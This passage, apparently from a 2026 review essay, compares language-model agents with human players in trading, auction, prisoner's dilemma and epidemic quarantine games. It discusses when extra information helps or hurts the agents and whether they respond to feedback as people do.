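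One might hope that these differences would disappear as models improve. So far they haven't. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in trading, bargaining and auction games. They varied how much agents knew about what goods were worth to one another. Agents either learned only how the others ranked the goods (or, in the auction, the order of the buyers' and sellers' values) or also learned the exact values. The table gives the share of the possible gains that each group of identical agents achieved:

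| Model | Trade, ranking only | Trade, exact values | Auction, ranking only | Auction, exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% | 94% | 92% |

Exact values had opposite effects on two versions of GPT-6 in the same trading game. Sol's gains fell from 98% to 91%, while those of Luna, the weaker trader, rose from 69% to 79%.

In the auction, extra information can do harm even when agents understand the game. Suppose a seller would accept 40 for something that a buyer values at 80. If neither knows the other's limit, the seller might ask for 55 and the buyer might offer 65, and they trade. If both know the limits, the seller might ask for 75 and the buyer might offer 45, and they miss a trade that would have benefited both. Each agent made only one offer, so they couldn't correct this. Knowing the exact values cut Claude Opus 5.5's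 gains from 95% to 64% and Grok 4.7's from 97% to 62%.

More information can also help these models. With ten goods to trade instead of two, nine of the ten models gained more when they had exact values, because good trades were harder to find without them.

These results support Ilami and Heydari's warning against assuming that transparency is best. But they show that payoffs alone don't determine whether information helps, since different models responded in opposite ways to the same payoffs. Erdogan and colleagues disclosed agents' values rather than their past actions, so we can't tell from their games whether stronger models would copy free-riders.

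### Can agents stand in for people?

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, and all of them report at least one difference. Even when agents match people's average behaviour, that doesn't establish that they change their behaviour for the same reasons, which is the important question for research on feedback.

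*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with LLM agents in place of the participants. The human participants had played a prisoner's dilemma either on a grid, where everyone had four neighbours, or on an uneven network, where they had between 2 and 16. In a control version, everyone's neighbours changed each round. The agents played on the same networks, and each saw what its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round.

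The researchers tried nine open models on the grid and continued with a version of Llama 4, because its average cooperation was closest to that of the human players. Its results were:

| Network | Average cooperation, people | Average cooperation, agents | Spread between people | Spread between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% | 29% | 17 points | 7 points |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 41% | 31% | 16 points | 15 points |
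| Grid, changing neighbours | 29% | 24% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32% | 36% | 21 points | 9 points |

(The spread is the standard deviation of how often each player cooperated.)

The agents reproduced the early drop in cooperation and the stable period that followed. On the grid, this is a weak test because the researchers had chosen the model for its similarity to people there. In three of the four conditions, the agents differed from one another much less than people did. In two conditions, identical players cooperating at random at the average human rate would have matched the differences between people better than the language model did.

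On both networks, people cooperated more when they kept the same neighbours. The agents did so on the grid but not on the uneven network. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch over 100 rounds. People cooperated more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, while the models generally cooperated slightly less with a fixed partner.

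The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbours. On the grid, the chance that an agent who had just cooperated would do so again typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points, given the same share of cooperating neighbours. When more of their neighbours cooperated, agents who had just defected changed their chance of cooperating in the opposite direction to people.

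A simulation whose agents respond to feedback differently from people can still match the average cooperation rate, but it will mispredict cooperation when the feedback changes. Suppose 37% of players cooperate in each of two populations. In the first, everyone cooperates with a probability of 37% whatever they see. In the second, the probability is 18.5% plus half the share of cooperators they see. Both populations stay at 37% when players see the true share, but if everyone reads that 80% cooperated, the first stays at 37% and the second rises to 58.5%.

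Larger models may respond more like people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used the strategy method with models from the same family as Ilami and Heydari's. When told that others gave one more token on average, the 7-billion-parameter model gave about 0.3 tokens more. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.5 to 0.7 more, an increase similar to that of human conditional cooperators.

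But this didn't make the larger model behave like people over ten rounds. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. Teo concludes that models settle on a level of cooperation at the start and don't revise it as people do. That can't be true of every setting, since Ilami and Heydari's 7-billion-parameter model did change its contributions in response to others. Teo's agents also saw other players' contributions, so even with nearly the same model, the results can depend heavily on the instructions and the size of the group.

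### An epidemic game with agents

There is less evidence on infection games. *The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) built agents to resemble students who had played a smartphone epidemic game at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad. Players decided every day whether to quarantine, rather than whether to vaccinate. Quarantine earned 5 points and prevented infection that day, while staying active earned 10 or 15 points, depending on the player's group. Each agent received one student's survey answers about how likely and how serious an infection would be.

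Agents were more likely to quarantine if their student thought infection would be serious. The odds of quarantining rose by about 39% for each extra point on a six-point scale of perceived seriousness. This isn't surprising, because the prompt included the agent's beliefs and an instruction to use them in deciding.

Ferencz and colleagues also compare how well their statistical models explain quarantine decisions, with a score of 0.055 for agents and 0.072 for students. The similar scores show only that beliefs predicted both groups' choices about equally badly. The scores could be the same even if agents and people responded to beliefs in opposite ways. Strong health beliefs changed how much students cared about the cost of quarantine, but the agents didn't show this effect.

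Each of the four language models played the main game only once, so differences between them could be due to chance. In a smaller test, Llama 3 70B almost always gave the same answer when given the same prompt again. The least consistent model, Nemotron 120B, gave its more common answer only about seven times in ten.

The published prompt gave agents the share of their contacts who were infected, but no information about infections in the whole population or how many others were in quarantine. The experiment therefore shows how agents behave with local news of infections, but doesn't test whether global news would change their behavior. The closest equivalent for vaccination is *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2025). Its agents read one another's posts and a broadcast figure for disease risk, but they stated their attitudes to a vaccine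 instead of playing for points.

Researchers could easily change one line of the epidemic prompt so that agents see infections in the whole population instead of among their contacts. Finding out whether people would react as the agents do is harder. McCool and colleagues' quarantine game will vary this information among real players in 2027, so researchers could publish the agents' predictions beforehand and check them against the results.
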